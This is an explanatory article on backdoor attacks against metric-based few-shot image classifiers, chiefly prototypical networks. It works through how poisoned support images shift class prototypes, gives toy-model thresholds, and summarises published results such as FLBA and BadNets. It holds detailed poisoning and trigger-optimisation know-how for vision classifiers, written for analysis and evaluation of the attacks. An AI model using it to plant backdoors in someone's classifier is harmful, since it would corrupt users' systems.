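# Backdoor attacks that shift class prototypes in metric-based few-shot learning

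## What are a prototypical network and a backdoor attack?

A few-shot classifier is a machine-learning system that learns to distinguish new categories using a handful of labelled examples of each. Many few-shot classifiers are metric-based, meaning they classify by distance. A neural network turns each image into a list of numbers, which can be treated as a point in space. The classifier averages the points of each class to get that class's prototype, and gives a new image the label of the nearest prototype. A backdoor attack tampers with a classifier so that it still works on ordinary inputs but gives a label chosen by the attacker to any input that carries a secret pattern. An attacker can try to do this to a metric-based classifier by moving one prototype close to the points the network produces for inputs with the pattern.

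Little research examines backdoor attacks on prototypical networks. The main published test is *Does Few-shot Learning Suffer from Backdoor Attacks?* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2024), which used photographs and several kinds of few-shot classifier. The rest of the evidence comes from the geometry of prototypes and from attacks on ordinary classifiers, which do not always carry over to few-shot learning.

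### The few-shot task

Suppose an ecologist wants to sort photographs into five bird species and has five labelled photographs of each. The 25 labelled photographs are the *support set*, and each unlabelled photograph the classifier must sort is a *query*. A task with N classes and K support examples per class is an *N-way K-shot task*, so this one is 5-way 5-shot. Liu and colleagues used this size for most of their attacks.

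Twenty-five photographs are far too few to train a deep network. In *Prototypical Networks for Few-shot Learning*, Snell, Swersky and Zemel (2017) warn that a model retrained on so little data would severely overfit, meaning it would fit those photographs but fail on others. The usual remedy is to first train a network on other classes that have plenty of examples, then reuse it.

Researchers measure accuracy by simulating many such tasks. In *A Closer Look at Few-shot Classification*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2019) used 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species. They trained on 100 species, used 50 to choose among versions of the trained network, and kept the last 50 for testing. For each test task, they drew five test species at random, with five support photographs and 16 queries per species. They averaged accuracy over 600 tasks.

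### The prototypical network

The prototypical network (ProtoNet) of Snell and colleagues has one trainable part, the *encoder*. The encoder is a neural network $f$ that turns an image $x$ into a vector $f(x)$, called the image's *embedding*. On miniImageNet, a standard benchmark with 100 classes of colour photographs, their embeddings have 1,600 numbers.

Training runs in *episodes*, each imitating a few-shot task. The training program picks some classes at random from the training data, picks a few images of each as a support set and some others as queries, and classifies the queries as described below. It then adjusts the encoder's parameters to raise the probability of the correct answers. The next episode uses other classes. After thousands of episodes, the encoder tends to place images of the same class close together, even when that class was absent from training. Snell and colleagues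 found that making training harder than the test helps. For 5-way 5-shot tests on miniImageNet, they trained with 20 classes per episode.

After that the encoder stays fixed. When the ecologist supplies the support set, the ProtoNet embeds the five photographs of each species and takes their mean. If $S_k$ is the set of the K support examples of class $k$, the prototype of that class is

$$c_k = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{x_i \in S_k} f(x_i).$$

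(Snell and colleagues use the letters differently: their N counts support examples and their K counts classes.) For a query $x$, the ProtoNet computes the squared distance from $f(x)$ to each prototype and turns the distances into probabilities with a softmax, a formula that makes any set of scores positive and lets them add up to 1:

$$p(y=k \mid x) = \frac{\exp\left(-\lVert f(x)-c_k\rVert^2\right)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp\left(-\lVert f(x)-c_j\rVert^2\right)}.$$

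If the squared distances from a photograph to the five prototypes are 1, 3, 4, 5 and 6, the nearest species gets a probability of about 83% and the second nearest about 11%. The nearest species always gets the highest probability, so the network predicts the species whose prototype is closest to the photograph.

Snell and colleagues also expand the squared distance. The term $\lVert f(x)\rVert^2$ is the same for every class and drops out, which leaves the score $2c_k^\top f(x) - \lVert c_k\rVert^2$. This is a linear classifier whose weights come directly from the prototypes. The border between two classes is a flat surface halfway between their prototypes, at right angles to the line that joins them, so moving one prototype moves every border of its class.

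The ecologist does no training on the support set. All of a ProtoNet's parameters lie in the embedding function, as *Meta-Learning for Semi-Supervised Few-Shot Classification* (2018) points out, and that function is already trained when the support set arrives. A support photograph therefore affects the classifier only as one of K vectors in an average, with a weight of one fifth in a 5-shot task. Most backdoor attacks rely on a training run in which a network learns to link the secret pattern to the attacker's label, which does not happen here.

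Methods other than ProtoNets also use class means. *Meta-Baseline* (2020) describes a network that is first trained as an ordinary classifier on many classes. Its encoder is then used in few-shot tasks to compare new examples with class means. The comparison uses cosine similarity, which depends on the angle between two vectors, whereas a ProtoNet uses distance.

Several rival designs recur in the experiments on backdoors and on few-shot learning generally:

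- *Matching networks* compare the query with each support example separately and then combine the similarities class by class. With one example per class they are equivalent to ProtoNets, as *A Survey of Deep Meta-Learning* (2020) notes.
- *Relation networks* replace the fixed distance with a small trained network that scores how well a query matches a class.
- *MAML* (model-agnostic meta-learning) takes a few gradient steps on the support set and so alters the network's own parameters for each task.
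- *Baseline++* freezes the encoder and trains a new last layer on the support set, with one weight vector per class and cosine similarity as the score. (Its plainer relative, Baseline, fits an ordinary linear layer.)

Chen and colleagues found that the designs had similar accuracy on the bird photographs. With a small four-layer encoder, the ProtoNet reached 76.4% in 5-way 5-shot tasks, and the four designs in the list ranged from 75.3% to 79.3%. These differences give little reason to choose one design over another, so a real difference in security could decide the choice.

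### The backdoor

*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) set out the scheme that many later attacks vary. The attacker copies some of the training images, stamps a small pattern on the copies, gives them the label the attacker wants, and trains the network on the mixture. Gu and colleagues first tried this on handwritten digits, using a single bright pixel in the bottom right corner as the pattern. The error rate on clean digits rose by at most 0.17 percentage points, and the network failed to give the attacker's label to at most 0.09% of stamped digits.

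They then tested the attack on traffic signs, using a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note as the pattern. The tampered network classified 90.3% of the stamped stop signs as speed-limit signs, while its average accuracy on clean signs was 89.3%, compared with 90.0% for an untampered network. When they stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, the network labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

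The attacker in this scheme wants the classifier to pass the user's accuracy check but mislabel stamped inputs. A check on clean images cannot reveal the backdoor, because the backdoor does not affect how the classifier labels them. The method is old but still used for comparison; *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints* (2026) measures how detectable it and other attacks are.

The secret pattern is the *trigger*, and the class the attacker wants the model to predict is the *target class*. For a classifier that works by distance, the *trigger region* is the part of the embedding space where inputs containing the trigger are mapped.

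Attackers can poison examples in two ways. In *dirty-label* poisoning, the label is wrong. For example, a photograph of a woodpecker with the trigger on it is labelled "kingfisher". In *clean-label* poisoning, a photograph of a kingfisher is labelled correctly, but the attacker has altered its pixels. The difference matters more in few-shot learning than elsewhere because inspecting 25 images by hand is practical, while inspecting a million is not. Liu and colleagues argue that a victim would easily notice and correct a wrong label in such a small set.

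The amount of poison also needs a definition suited to small numbers. Work on ordinary classifiers, such as *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025), measures poisoned examples as a share of the whole training set. A prototype is the mean of one class, so the share within that class is more informative. The *poisoned fraction*, q, is the number of poisoned examples of a class divided by K. One poisoned kingfisher among the ecologist's photographs is 4% of the support set, but q is 0.2. Liu and colleagues put the usual share in attacks on ordinary classifiers at less than 0.1. An attacker cannot poison so small a share of a 5-shot class, because one photograph is already 0.2 of it.

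### Success rate, accuracy and chance

The *attack success rate* (ASR) is the share of triggered queries that the classifier assigns to the target class. *Benign accuracy* (BA) is the poisoned classifier's accuracy on queries without the trigger. Both are needed to judge an attack, because a classifier that labeled every bird a kingfisher would have an ASR of 100% but a BA of 20%.

An ASR also has to be compared with a baseline. In a 5-way task with equally many queries from each class, a trigger that does nothing still gives an ASR of about 20% if the count includes queries that truly belong to the target class. Liu and colleagues measured 17.3% for a clean ProtoNet, 18.1% for MAML and 19.2% for Baseline++, which suggests that they included these queries. Their clean ProtoNet classified 69.9% of ordinary queries correctly. If its errors were spread evenly over the four wrong classes, it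 would assign only about 7.5% of the queries from other classes to the target class. An ASR counted this way therefore includes correct answers, and a value of 22% or 23% is not evidence of a working backdoor.

### Other attacks that look similar

*Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* (Gao, Doan and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes backdoors from two older kinds of attack. One is conventional data poisoning, which is untargeted. The attacker wants the classifier to do badly on clean inputs and doesn't care which wrong labels it gives. *Towards A Conceptually Simple Defensive Approach for Few-shot classifiers* (Tan, Chong and colleagues, 2021) studies a similar attack on few-shot classifiers, including ProtoNets. The attacker replaces all support images of one class with slightly altered versions that still look right to a person, and the classifier then mislabels most genuine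 queries of that class. This attack uses no trigger, and the user could discover the damage by testing the classifier on clean, labelled images of the class, though a user with five photographs per species may have none to spare.

To create an *adversarial example*, the attacker computes a small change to one input at the time of use so that a clean classifier gets it wrong. A universal adversarial patch, a single pattern that makes a clean classifier fail on many inputs, falls between an adversarial example and a backdoor. Gao and colleagues describe it as a "ghost" backdoor. They distinguish it from a trigger because the attacker may choose any pattern as a trigger, while the patch depends on the model. This distinction is less clear when an attacker designs the trigger by computing gradients through the victim's encoder, as Liu and colleagues do. The sensible control is to show the same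 triggered queries to a classifier built from clean support images, because any attack success that remains is not due to the poison.

### Where an attacker can get in

*SoK* (2025), a review of how researchers evaluate backdoor defences, lists poisoned data, malicious code and directly altered weights as the ways to plant a backdoor in an ordinary classifier. In a classifier built on prototypes, an attacker can target the support set, the encoder and, in some systems, the prototypes that several parties exchange.

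Liu and colleagues chose the support set as the attacker's point of access. Few-shot learning is used when examples are scarce, because the species or disease is rare or because privacy or copyright restricts their collection. A user who cannot collect five trustworthy images may take them from an untrustworthy source. The ecologist, for example, might download photographs of a rare heron from an open image site to which the attacker has uploaded them. Liu and colleagues assume that the encoder is clean and that the attacker has a copy of it. Such a *white-box attacker* knows the encoder's parameters and can compute gradients through it. This access is a strong assumption, though less so when the victim uses a popular public encoder.

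Few users train their own encoder, which gives attackers another way to plant a backdoor. Gu and colleagues describe an attacker who trains a backdoored network and uploads it to an online repository, where users download it and adapt it to their own tasks. A ProtoNet user would not train the encoder any further, so there would be no later training to weaken the backdoor. But the attacker must finish the encoder before anyone knows which classes the ecologist will define, and the target class may not exist yet.

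In federated learning, several parties build a classifier together without pooling their data. For example, three hospitals may want to classify skin lesions but not be allowed to share patients' images. In prototype-based federated learning, each hospital sends only its mean embedding for each diagnosis to a central server, which combines these into global prototypes that all the hospitals use. A single dishonest or compromised participant can send a false mean, and the server has no images to check it against. *BAPFL* (2025) exploits this weakness. The attacker has to work indirectly, through the global prototypes, whereas in ordinary federated learning the participants share full model parameters, which an attacker can use to directly affect how triggered images are classified.

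## How does poisoned support data move a prototype, and when do triggered images follow?

Suppose the attacker has supplied one of the ecologist's five kingfisher photographs, which the ProtoNet averages with the other four. Let $\bar c$ be the mean embedding of the clean photographs of the target class, and $\bar p$ the mean embedding of the poisoned ones. With a poisoned fraction q, the prototype of the target class becomes

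$$c_t' = (1-q)\,\bar c + q\,\bar p = \bar c + q(\bar p-\bar c).$$

If a share q of the support images is poisoned, the prototype moves that share of the way along a straight line from the clean mean to the poisoned mean. With one poisoned photograph in five, it moves a fifth of the way. The backdoor works if this shift brings the kingfisher prototype closer to the triggered queries than any other prototype is.

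The same arithmetic appears in earlier work on network security. Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, analysed a detector that raises an alarm when an input lies too far from the mean of recent inputs. If a new point replaces an old one among n stored points, the mean moves by 1/n of the difference between them. An attacker who wants the detector to accept a malicious input can first send a series of acceptable points that drag the mean towards it. Each point works best on the straight line from the mean to the malicious input, as far from the mean as the detector will accept.

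A ProtoNet has no such acceptance limit. In principle, a single poisoned photograph in five could move the prototype exactly onto the trigger region if its embedding lay in the same direction from the clean mean as that region and five times as far away. The encoder may not produce such an embedding for any photograph, let alone for one that still looks like a kingfisher. The calculations below therefore assume that the embeddings of poisoned photographs are no further from the clean mean than those of triggered queries.

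The prototype's movement depends only on the average displacement of the support embeddings. If one photograph's embedding moves all the way to the trigger region, the prototype ends up in the same place as if all five had moved a fifth of the way. The attack by Liu and colleagues spreads the displacement in this way. They alter every support photograph but change no pixel by more than 8 of 255 brightness levels, and they justify poisoning the whole support set on the grounds that the changes are invisible. Because every example is poisoned, q is 1, but each embedding may have moved only slightly. q therefore measures an attack's strength only when the displacement of each poisoned example is also known.

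### How the border moves

With squared Euclidean distance, the border between the target class $t$ and another class $j$ is flat wherever the prototypes are, so poisoning can only shift and tilt it, not bend it around the triggered images. For a query with embedding $z$, the margin in favour of the target is the squared distance from $z$ to the prototype $c_j$ minus its squared distance to the target prototype $c_t$.

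To see which queries benefit, let $d=\bar p-\bar c$ be the displacement from the clean mean to the poisoned mean. Moving the target's prototype from $\bar c$ to $\bar c+qd$ changes the margin by

$$2q\,d^\top(z-\bar c)-q^2\lVert d\rVert^2.$$

The first term grows with the query's distance from the clean mean in the direction of the poison. The second reduces every query's margin by the same amount. A clean kingfisher image close to $\bar c$ gains almost nothing from the first term, so it loses some of its margin, while a triggered image far out in the direction of $d$ gains a lot.

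The border passes through the midpoint between the two prototypes, which moves only half as far as the target's prototype. The border also tilts when the line between the prototypes turns. A small tilt has little effect near the classes but a large effect far from them, where a strong trigger puts its images.

*FCert* (Wang, Zou and Jia, 2024) illustrates this with a diagram in which one poisoned support image moves a linear border until a dog is classified as a cat. The paper also describes *feature collision*, an attack on a single test image that the attacker knows in advance. The attacker slightly alters a support image of the target class so that its embedding nearly coincides with the test image's. If the two coincide exactly, then by the prototype formula the test image's distance to the target's prototype is multiplied by 1 − q. With one poisoned image in five, the attack succeeds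 whenever the target's clean prototype was less than 1.25 times as far from the test image as the nearest other prototype.

A backdoor attacker does not know the queries in advance, so the same poison has to work for all of them. This requires a trigger that moves very different images in a common direction. A trigger that moves each image far but in a different direction has little effect on the margin, which depends only on the component of the movement along $d$.

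### A trigger that erases the image

A toy model illustrates these conditions, though it is not taken from a published source or measured on a real encoder. Every image of class $i$ has the embedding $a\,e_i$, where the $e_i$ are orthogonal unit vectors, so the classes have no internal scatter and any two class means are $\sqrt2\,a$ apart. The trigger acts with strength $b$ along a direction $u$ that is orthogonal to every $e_i$.

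In Case 1, the simplest, the trigger overwhelms the image's content and sends every image to the same point, $b\,u$. This point is equally far from all five clean prototypes, so without poison no class is favored. In a real task, one prototype would be slightly closer, and its class would receive all the triggered queries. A target class chosen beforehand would be that class in about one task in five, giving an average ASR of 20%.

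Now the attacker adds a support photograph that carries the trigger. The squared distance from the trigger point to the target's prototype falls from $a^2+b^2$ to $(1-q)^2(a^2+b^2)$, while the other distances stay the same. Any $q$ above 0 breaks the tie, so every triggered image is classified as the target class. Clean images of the target class are still classified correctly as long as $q^2(a^2+b^2)<2a^2$. If one photograph in five is poisoned ($q=1/5$), this condition becomes $b<7a$.

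The exact tie is unrealistic, but the conclusion still holds if the distances differ somewhat. By the same reasoning as for feature collision, one poisoned photograph in five is enough if the target's clean prototype is less than 1.25 times as far from the trigger point as the nearest other prototype is.

Research on ordinary classifiers suggests that patterns close to this ideal exist. *FG-UAP* (2022) describes a way to compute a single perturbation that can be added to any image to make the features of different images similar. The perturbation can also move those features towards a class the attacker chooses. The method still works, but less well, when the attacker computes the perturbation from only 32 or 64 images. These perturbations cover the whole image, whereas the trigger of Liu and colleagues is a 16 × 16 pixel patch on an 84 × 84 image, less than 4% of its area.

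### A trigger that adds to the image

In Case 2, a weaker trigger leaves the image's content recognisable to the encoder. The trigger adds $b\,u$ to each image's embedding, so a triggered woodpecker lands at $a\,e_{\text{woodpecker}}+b\,u$. The attacker puts the trigger on real kingfisher photographs, so their labels remain correct. The kingfisher prototype moves to $a\,e_{\text{kingfisher}}+qb\,u$.

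The squared distance from the triggered woodpecker to the woodpecker prototype is $b^2$. Its squared distance to the kingfisher prototype is $2a^2+(1-q)^2b^2$. The attack succeeds when the second number is smaller, which gives

$$b^2(2q-q^2)>2a^2.$$

A clean kingfisher lies $qb$ away from its own prototype and $\sqrt2\,a$ away from every other, so it keeps its label as long as

$$\sqrt2\,a>qb.$$

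If one photograph in five is poisoned, both conditions hold only if b/a is between 2.36 and 7.07. The table gives the squared distances for three trigger strengths, with $a=1$ and $q=0.2$.

| Trigger strength b | Triggered woodpecker to woodpecker prototype | Triggered woodpecker to kingfisher prototype | Clean kingfisher to kingfisher prototype | Clean kingfisher to any other prototype | Outcome |
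|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.00 | 4.56 | 0.16 | 2.00 | Attack fails |
| 3 | 9.00 | 7.76 | 0.36 | 2.00 | Attack succeeds and clean images keep their labels |
| 8 | 64.00 | 42.96 | 2.56 | 2.00 | Attack succeeds but clean kingfishers lose their label |

The trigger has to move each image by 1.67 to 5 times the distance between two class means, which is a more natural unit than $a$. A small patch must therefore change the embedding more than replacing a woodpecker with a kingfisher would. A strong trigger helps because it moves an image so far from all the classes that the ratios between its distances to them are close to 1. A small movement of one prototype is then enough to change which is closest.

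Above the upper limit, triggered images still receive the target label, but the classifier mislabels every clean kingfisher. In a balanced 5-way task, this lowers BA from 100% to 80%, which the user might notice, so an attacker has a reason to limit how far the prototype moves. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *MASTERKEY*, faced the same trade-off when attacking systems that recognise people by their voices. They call the mean of a speaker's clean and poisoned recordings the "drifted centroid" and design the poison to lie as close as possible to the speakers' clean means, so that the system still works for legitimate users.

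Dirty labels make the attack somewhat easier in the toy model. If the poisoned photograph is a triggered woodpecker labelled "kingfisher", the prototype moves towards both woodpeckers and the trigger. The minimum b/a falls from 2.36 to 1.89 for triggered woodpeckers and to 2.16 for triggered images of the other species.

Liu and colleagues used t-SNE, which draws high-dimensional points in two dimensions, to plot the embeddings of images with and without several triggers. Images with the fixed patch from BadNets lay close to clean images, which corresponds to a small b. Liu and colleagues instead computed their trigger through the encoder, taking 100 gradient steps to maximise the cosine distance between each image's embedding with and without the patch. Images with this trigger lay apart from the clean ones. t-SNE preserves neighbourhoods better than distances, so the plot does not give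 a value for b/a.

Their objective also rewards only the size of the displacement. It does not require different images to move in the same direction, although only the shared part of their displacements can contribute to the prototype shift. Also rewarding agreement between the displaced embeddings would better fit the geometry of a ProtoNet.

The effect of patch size fits the idea that strength matters. On Baseline++, Liu and colleagues enlarged the computed patch from 6 × 6 to 26 × 26 pixels, and the ASR rose from 36.6% to 99.1%. The same change to the BadNets patch raised its ASR only from 33.3% to 37.8%. This evidence is indirect for ProtoNets because Baseline++ trains a last layer, which can adapt to the trigger in ways that a class mean cannot.

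### Pushing the other prototypes away

An attacker who can alter the whole support set can also move the other prototypes away from the trigger region. Liu and colleagues do both. For photographs of the target class, they compute an *attractive perturbation*, a faint change that moves each photograph's embedding closer to that of the same photograph with the trigger. For photographs of the other classes, they compute a *repulsive perturbation*, which moves each embedding away from that of its triggered version. A second term in each calculation keeps the altered embedding near the original to protect BA.

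In the toy model, let the target's prototype move towards the trigger by $sb$ and every other prototype move away from it by $rb$. The squared distance from a triggered woodpecker to its own prototype grows to $(1+r)^2b^2$, and its squared distance to the target's prototype is $2a^2+(1-s)^2b^2$. The attack succeeds when

$$b^2\left[(1+r)^2-(1-s)^2\right]>2a^2.$$

Attraction alone with $s=0.2$ gives the earlier threshold of 2.36 for $b/a$. Repulsion alone with $r=0.2$ gives a threshold of 2.13, even though the attacker has not changed the target class. Using both lowers the threshold to 1.58.

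Repulsion also relaxes the upper limit on trigger strength. Clean images now keep their labels as long as $|s^2-r^2|\,b^2<2a^2$, which always holds when $s=r$. In that case, clean images in every class lie the same distance $sb$ from their own prototype, and these displacements cancel when the classifier compares the classes.

Liu and colleagues measured the separate effects on Baseline++:

| Altered photographs | ASR | BA |
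|---|---|---|
| Target class only | 54.0% | 67.1% |
| Other classes only | 73.8% | 69.4% |
| All classes | 89.1% | 65.5% |

The order matches the toy model, but the comparison does not isolate the effect of the push's direction, because the number of altered images also differs. In a 5-way 5-shot task, the target class has five support photographs and the other classes have 20. BA was 71.4% without an attack, so attraction and repulsion together lowered accuracy somewhat, unlike in the toy model. Real classes overlap, and many images lie close enough to a border for a small shift to change their predicted label.

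In another experiment on Baseline++, Liu and colleagues varied how strongly the calculation held the altered embeddings to their original positions. Lowering the weight of this constraint from 2.5 to 1.0 for the target class raised the ASR from 84.8% to 94.4% and reduced BA from 65.6% to 63.1%. Lowering it by the same amount for the other classes raised the ASR from 82.1% to 92.8% and reduced BA from 67.1% to 63.1%. These weights roughly control s and r, so larger displacements make the attack more successful but reduce accuracy somewhat.

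Repulsion requires much more access than attraction. An attacker who uploads photographs of a rare heron may control the heron class but cannot alter the ecologist's own photographs of woodpeckers, so they have to rely on attraction and need a stronger trigger.

### Would the trigger work without the poison?

Poisoning a ProtoNet's support set changes the prototypes but not the embedding of a triggered query. The poison's contribution is therefore the attack success rate (ASR) with the poisoned support set minus the ASR with a clean one, using the same trigger and queries.

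In the toy model, a trigger can succeed without any poison if it also adds $h$ along the target's direction $e_t$. A triggered woodpecker then crosses into the target class whenever $h>a$, whatever the value of $b$. Such a trigger is a targeted universal adversarial patch, which moves the images to the prototype and leaves the prototype in place. *BAPFL* includes this approach in its attack on federated learning, where one term in the trigger's training objective is the distance between a triggered image's embedding and the target's global prototype.

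Targeted patterns of this kind work well on ordinary classifiers. *Transferable Universal Adversarial Perturbations Using Generative Models* (2020) reports that, across ten randomly chosen target classes, a single perturbation per class sent an average of 66.57% of images to that class, compared with 52.0% for an earlier method. Neither method involved poisoning, but a reader who did not see the control would take such a success rate for a strong backdoor.

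*Generate Universal Adversarial Perturbations for Few-Shot Learning* (Hu, Zou and colleagues, 2024) provides the closest evidence for few-shot classifiers. They computed one faint pattern from the encoder alone, without knowing the classes of the later tasks or aiming for a particular label, and added it to the queries while leaving the support set clean. In 5-way 5-shot tasks, it fooled ProtoNets on about 60% to 78% of queries, depending on the encoder and the datasets. Random guessing would be wrong 80% of the time, so at its most effective the pattern removed nearly all the information about the class. But sending every image to one arbitrary class would produce the same error rate as scattering images at random, and only a pattern that gathers images in one place would make a good trigger for the poison to exploit.

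The voice-recognition attack of Guo and colleagues shows how much the control can change how a result is interpreted. Their poison acts on the training of the encoder, not on a support set, but the same comparison between clean and poisoned systems applies. They played their trigger to six clean systems and tried to impersonate 310 enrolled speakers. It failed on three systems and succeeded for 4.68% of speakers on a fourth, but the attack success rate (ASR) on the remaining two was 52.2% and 64.1%. After poisoning, under one of two training methods, the ASR on those two systems was 87.5% and 79.6%, so the poison added about 35 and 16 percentage points. The trigger could succeed without poisoning because Guo and colleagues had designed it to resemble the average of many speakers.

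Liu and colleagues report an ASR for clean classifiers but do not state which trigger they put on the queries. The test is a proper control only if they used their own computed trigger; with another trigger or none, it establishes only the level of chance. Their trigger is not designed to favour a particular class, so its ASR on a clean support set should be close to 20% when averaged over many tasks with the target fixed in advance. It could be much higher if the attacker first checked which class the triggered images fell into and then chose that class as the target. A convincing experiment would fix the target beforehand and report the ASR with the clean support set for each task as well as the average.

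### Cosine distance

Some few-shot classifiers compare angles instead of distances. Snell and colleagues found that ProtoNets were substantially less accurate with cosine distance. They suggest this is because the mean is the best single representative of a group of points under squared Euclidean distance, and cosine distance is not in the family of measures for which this holds.

Under cosine distance, the border between two classes is still flat, but it always passes through the origin because the length of the query's embedding no longer affects the decision. Poisoning can rotate the border but cannot shift it sideways. Its effect depends on how much it changes the direction of the target's prototype, measured from the origin, so the origin's position matters here, though it is irrelevant to Euclidean distance.

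In the toy model, an erasing trigger works as before: any q above 0 gives the target's prototype a component along $u$ that the others lack. For an additive trigger on correctly labelled kingfishers, the success condition becomes

$$q\,b^2>a\sqrt{a^2+q^2b^2}.$$

With one poisoned photograph in five, the minimum b/a is 2.35, almost the same as the Euclidean 2.36. But the upper limit disappears, because a clean kingfisher always keeps some similarity to its own prototype and has none to the others, which are at right angles to it. Real classes are not at right angles, so if a prototype turned far enough, its clean images would eventually be misclassified too.

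The threshold of 2.35 assumes that the classifier averages the raw embeddings and then compares angles. A strongly triggered photograph has a long embedding, so it influences the direction of the average more than the others do. If the classifier first scales every embedding to length 1, each photograph has the same influence, and the minimum b/a rises to about 4.4. Normalising the embeddings before averaging them could therefore make this attack harder under cosine distance, at least in the toy model.

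## What happened when the attack was tried on a prototypical network?

Liu and colleagues published the Few-shot Learning Backdoor Attack (FLBA) at the AAAI conference in 2024. When they tried it on a prototypical network (ProtoNet), the classifier assigned 60.1% of triggered images to the target class. With four older backdoor attacks, the figure stayed near the 20% expected by chance.

Other researchers had already attacked few-shot classifiers through the support set. *Adversarial Attacks are a Surprisingly Strong Baseline for Poisoning Few-Shot Meta-Learners* (2022) describes adding adversarial examples to this set to cause general errors, mostly without a trigger. Kato, Takahashi and Suzuki (2023) showed in *Backdoor poisoning attacks against few-shot classifiers based on meta-learning* that a backdoor could work, but their experiments used MAML, which trains on the support set.

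### What the attacker knows and controls

The attacker has a copy of the clean encoder, knows which few-shot method the victim uses, and can alter the whole support set. In the ecologist's case, altering all 25 photographs is plausible if the ecologist downloads a ready-made labelled collection, but much less so if the photographs come from several places.

Liu and colleagues also suggest that owners of protected photographs could use the attack themselves. An owner who suspects that someone has built a classifier from the photographs could show it triggered queries and see whether it gives the target label. In this case, it is natural to assume that the attacker controls every photograph.

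### Computing the trigger

FLBA begins with the trigger, a square patch that replaces part of the image. Let $m$ be a mask that equals 1 inside the square and 0 elsewhere, and let $t$ be the pattern in the square. The triggered version of an image $x$ is

$$T(x) = (1-m)\odot x + m\odot t,$$

where $\odot$ means multiplication pixel by pixel. The attacker looks for the pattern

$$t^* = \arg\max_t \sum_{x} d\big(f(x),\,f(T(x))\big),$$

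where $d$ is the cosine distance, 1 minus the cosine of the angle between two embeddings. The sum can run over the support set or over some other random set of images.

The calculation closely resembles the search for a universal adversarial pattern, which involves no poisoning. *Universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2016) showed that such patterns exist for ordinary classifiers. *Downstream-agnostic Adversarial Examples* (2023) describes computing one from a pre-trained encoder, so that any later classifier that compares the encoder's outputs makes mistakes. FLBA's trigger has nearly the same objective, though it is a visible patch. It would probably cause many errors on a clean ProtoNet too, and the poison is meant to make the classifier give the attacker's label rather than another wrong one.

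### Hiding the trigger in the support set

The attacker does not put the patch on the support photographs, where the ecologist might see it, but adds the attractive and repulsive perturbations instead. To find the attractive perturbation $\delta$ for a photograph of the target class, the attacker solves

$$\min_\delta\; d\big(f(x+\delta),\,f(T(x))\big) + \lambda_1\, d\big(f(x+\delta),\,f(x)\big).$$

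The weight $\lambda_1$ sets the balance between moving the embedding towards the triggered version and keeping it near the original. To find the repulsive perturbation for a photograph of another class, the attacker solves

$$\max_\delta\; d\big(f(x+\delta),\,f(T(x))\big) - \lambda_2\, d\big(f(x+\delta),\,f(x)\big).$$

In both cases the attacker takes 80 gradient steps and, after each one, limits every pixel's change to 8 brightness levels.

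How far would these perturbations move a prototype? Liu and colleagues do not work this out, but it follows from the use of cosine distance. Let $\hat x$ and $\hat p$ be the embeddings of a photograph without and with the trigger, both scaled to length 1. The attractive objective is smallest when the altered embedding points in the direction of

$$\lambda_1\hat x+\hat p.$$

Liu and colleagues use an initial value of 1.5 for both weights. The ideal direction is then that of $0.6\,\hat x+0.4\,\hat p$, the average of three clean photographs and two triggered ones. At best, the faint perturbation on all five kingfisher photographs therefore turns the prototype about as much as a visible patch on two of them would. The repulsive objective is optimized in the direction $\lambda_2\hat x-\hat p$, so the woodpecker prototype turns away from the trigger.

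In the toy model with cosine distance, the two perturbations together make the attack much easier. If both reach their ideal directions, the trigger only has to turn each embedding by about 39°, which corresponds to b/a of 0.82, compared with 2.35 for a visible trigger on one kingfisher photograph in five. A real attack may fall short of this because the ideal embedding may be impossible to produce with a change of 8 brightness levels. Cosine distance also does not depend on the embedding's length, which matters in a ProtoNet that uses Euclidean distance. Liu and colleagues describe ProtoNets as comparing "the cosine similarity or distance" and do not specify which theirs used.

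### How the test was set up

Liu and colleagues ran the experiment on miniImageNet, which has 600 images per class. They used the standard split of 64 classes for training the encoder, 16 for choosing the best version and 20 for testing. The encoder was a ResNet12, a 12-layer network common in few-shot research. They trained the ProtoNet for 100 epochs on 5-way 5-shot episodes, the same size as the test tasks.

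FLBA's trigger was the 16 × 16 pixel patch. The results for each attack are averages over five repeats of a test on 600 random tasks.

| Attack | Trigger | Labels of the poisoned photographs | ASR | BA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | not specified | – | 17.3% | 69.9% |
| BadNets | fixed patch | wrong | 20.6% | 49.9% |
| Blended | second image laid faintly over the photograph | wrong | 21.1% | 50.5% |
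| Refool | imitation of a reflection | wrong | 17.1% | 51.1% |
| WaNet | slight warping of the photograph | wrong | 20.7% | 26.3% |
| FLBA | computed patch, hidden in the support set | right | 60.1% | 61.6% |

The four older attacks failed. They lowered accuracy by about 20 percentage points or more, and triggered images were no more likely than chance to receive the target label. FLBA lowered accuracy by 8.3 points, which is still noticeable, and raised the attack success rate to about three times chance.

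The 60.1% probably overstates how often FLBA changed a label to the target, because about a fifth of the triggered queries probably belonged to the target class already. If the classifier labelled all of those as the target, it gave the target label to about 50% of triggered images from the other classes. The true rate for images from other classes is therefore likely between 50% and 60%.

The table has no other clean-label attack (one that leaves the labels correct). Liu and colleagues tested three such attacks on the other few-shot methods but not on ProtoNets, arguing that these attacks compute their perturbations from a classifier's output and a ProtoNet has no classifier. This reason is weak because a ProtoNet does produce class probabilities, and an attacker with a copy of the encoder can compute gradients through them. FLBA also bases its own perturbations, which need only the encoder,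 on one of the three, the Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attack. Without these comparisons, nobody knows how much better FLBA is than a simple clean-label attack on a ProtoNet.

### Why the older triggers failed

The same kinds of trigger work well when a network trains on the poisoned data. *Boosting Backdoor Attack with A Learnable Poisoning Sample Selection Strategy* (2023) reports tests on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. With about 1% of the training images poisoned, chosen at random, BadNets reached an ASR of 64.8% and Blended reached 81.5%.

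Counted by class, the one per cent poisoning rate in that test is close to what a few-shot attacker uses. The attacker took five images from each of the other 99 classes and relabelled them as the target, which added 495 poisoned images to the 500 clean ones, so about half of the target class was poisoned. In a separate test of poisoning rates, Liu and colleagues define a dirty-label rate of 0.2 as one image from each class. If they also used that rate for the ProtoNet, which they do not specify, four of the nine photographs labelled "kingfisher" would have been poisoned. The poisoned share of the target class would then have been similar in the two experiments, although the results were very different.

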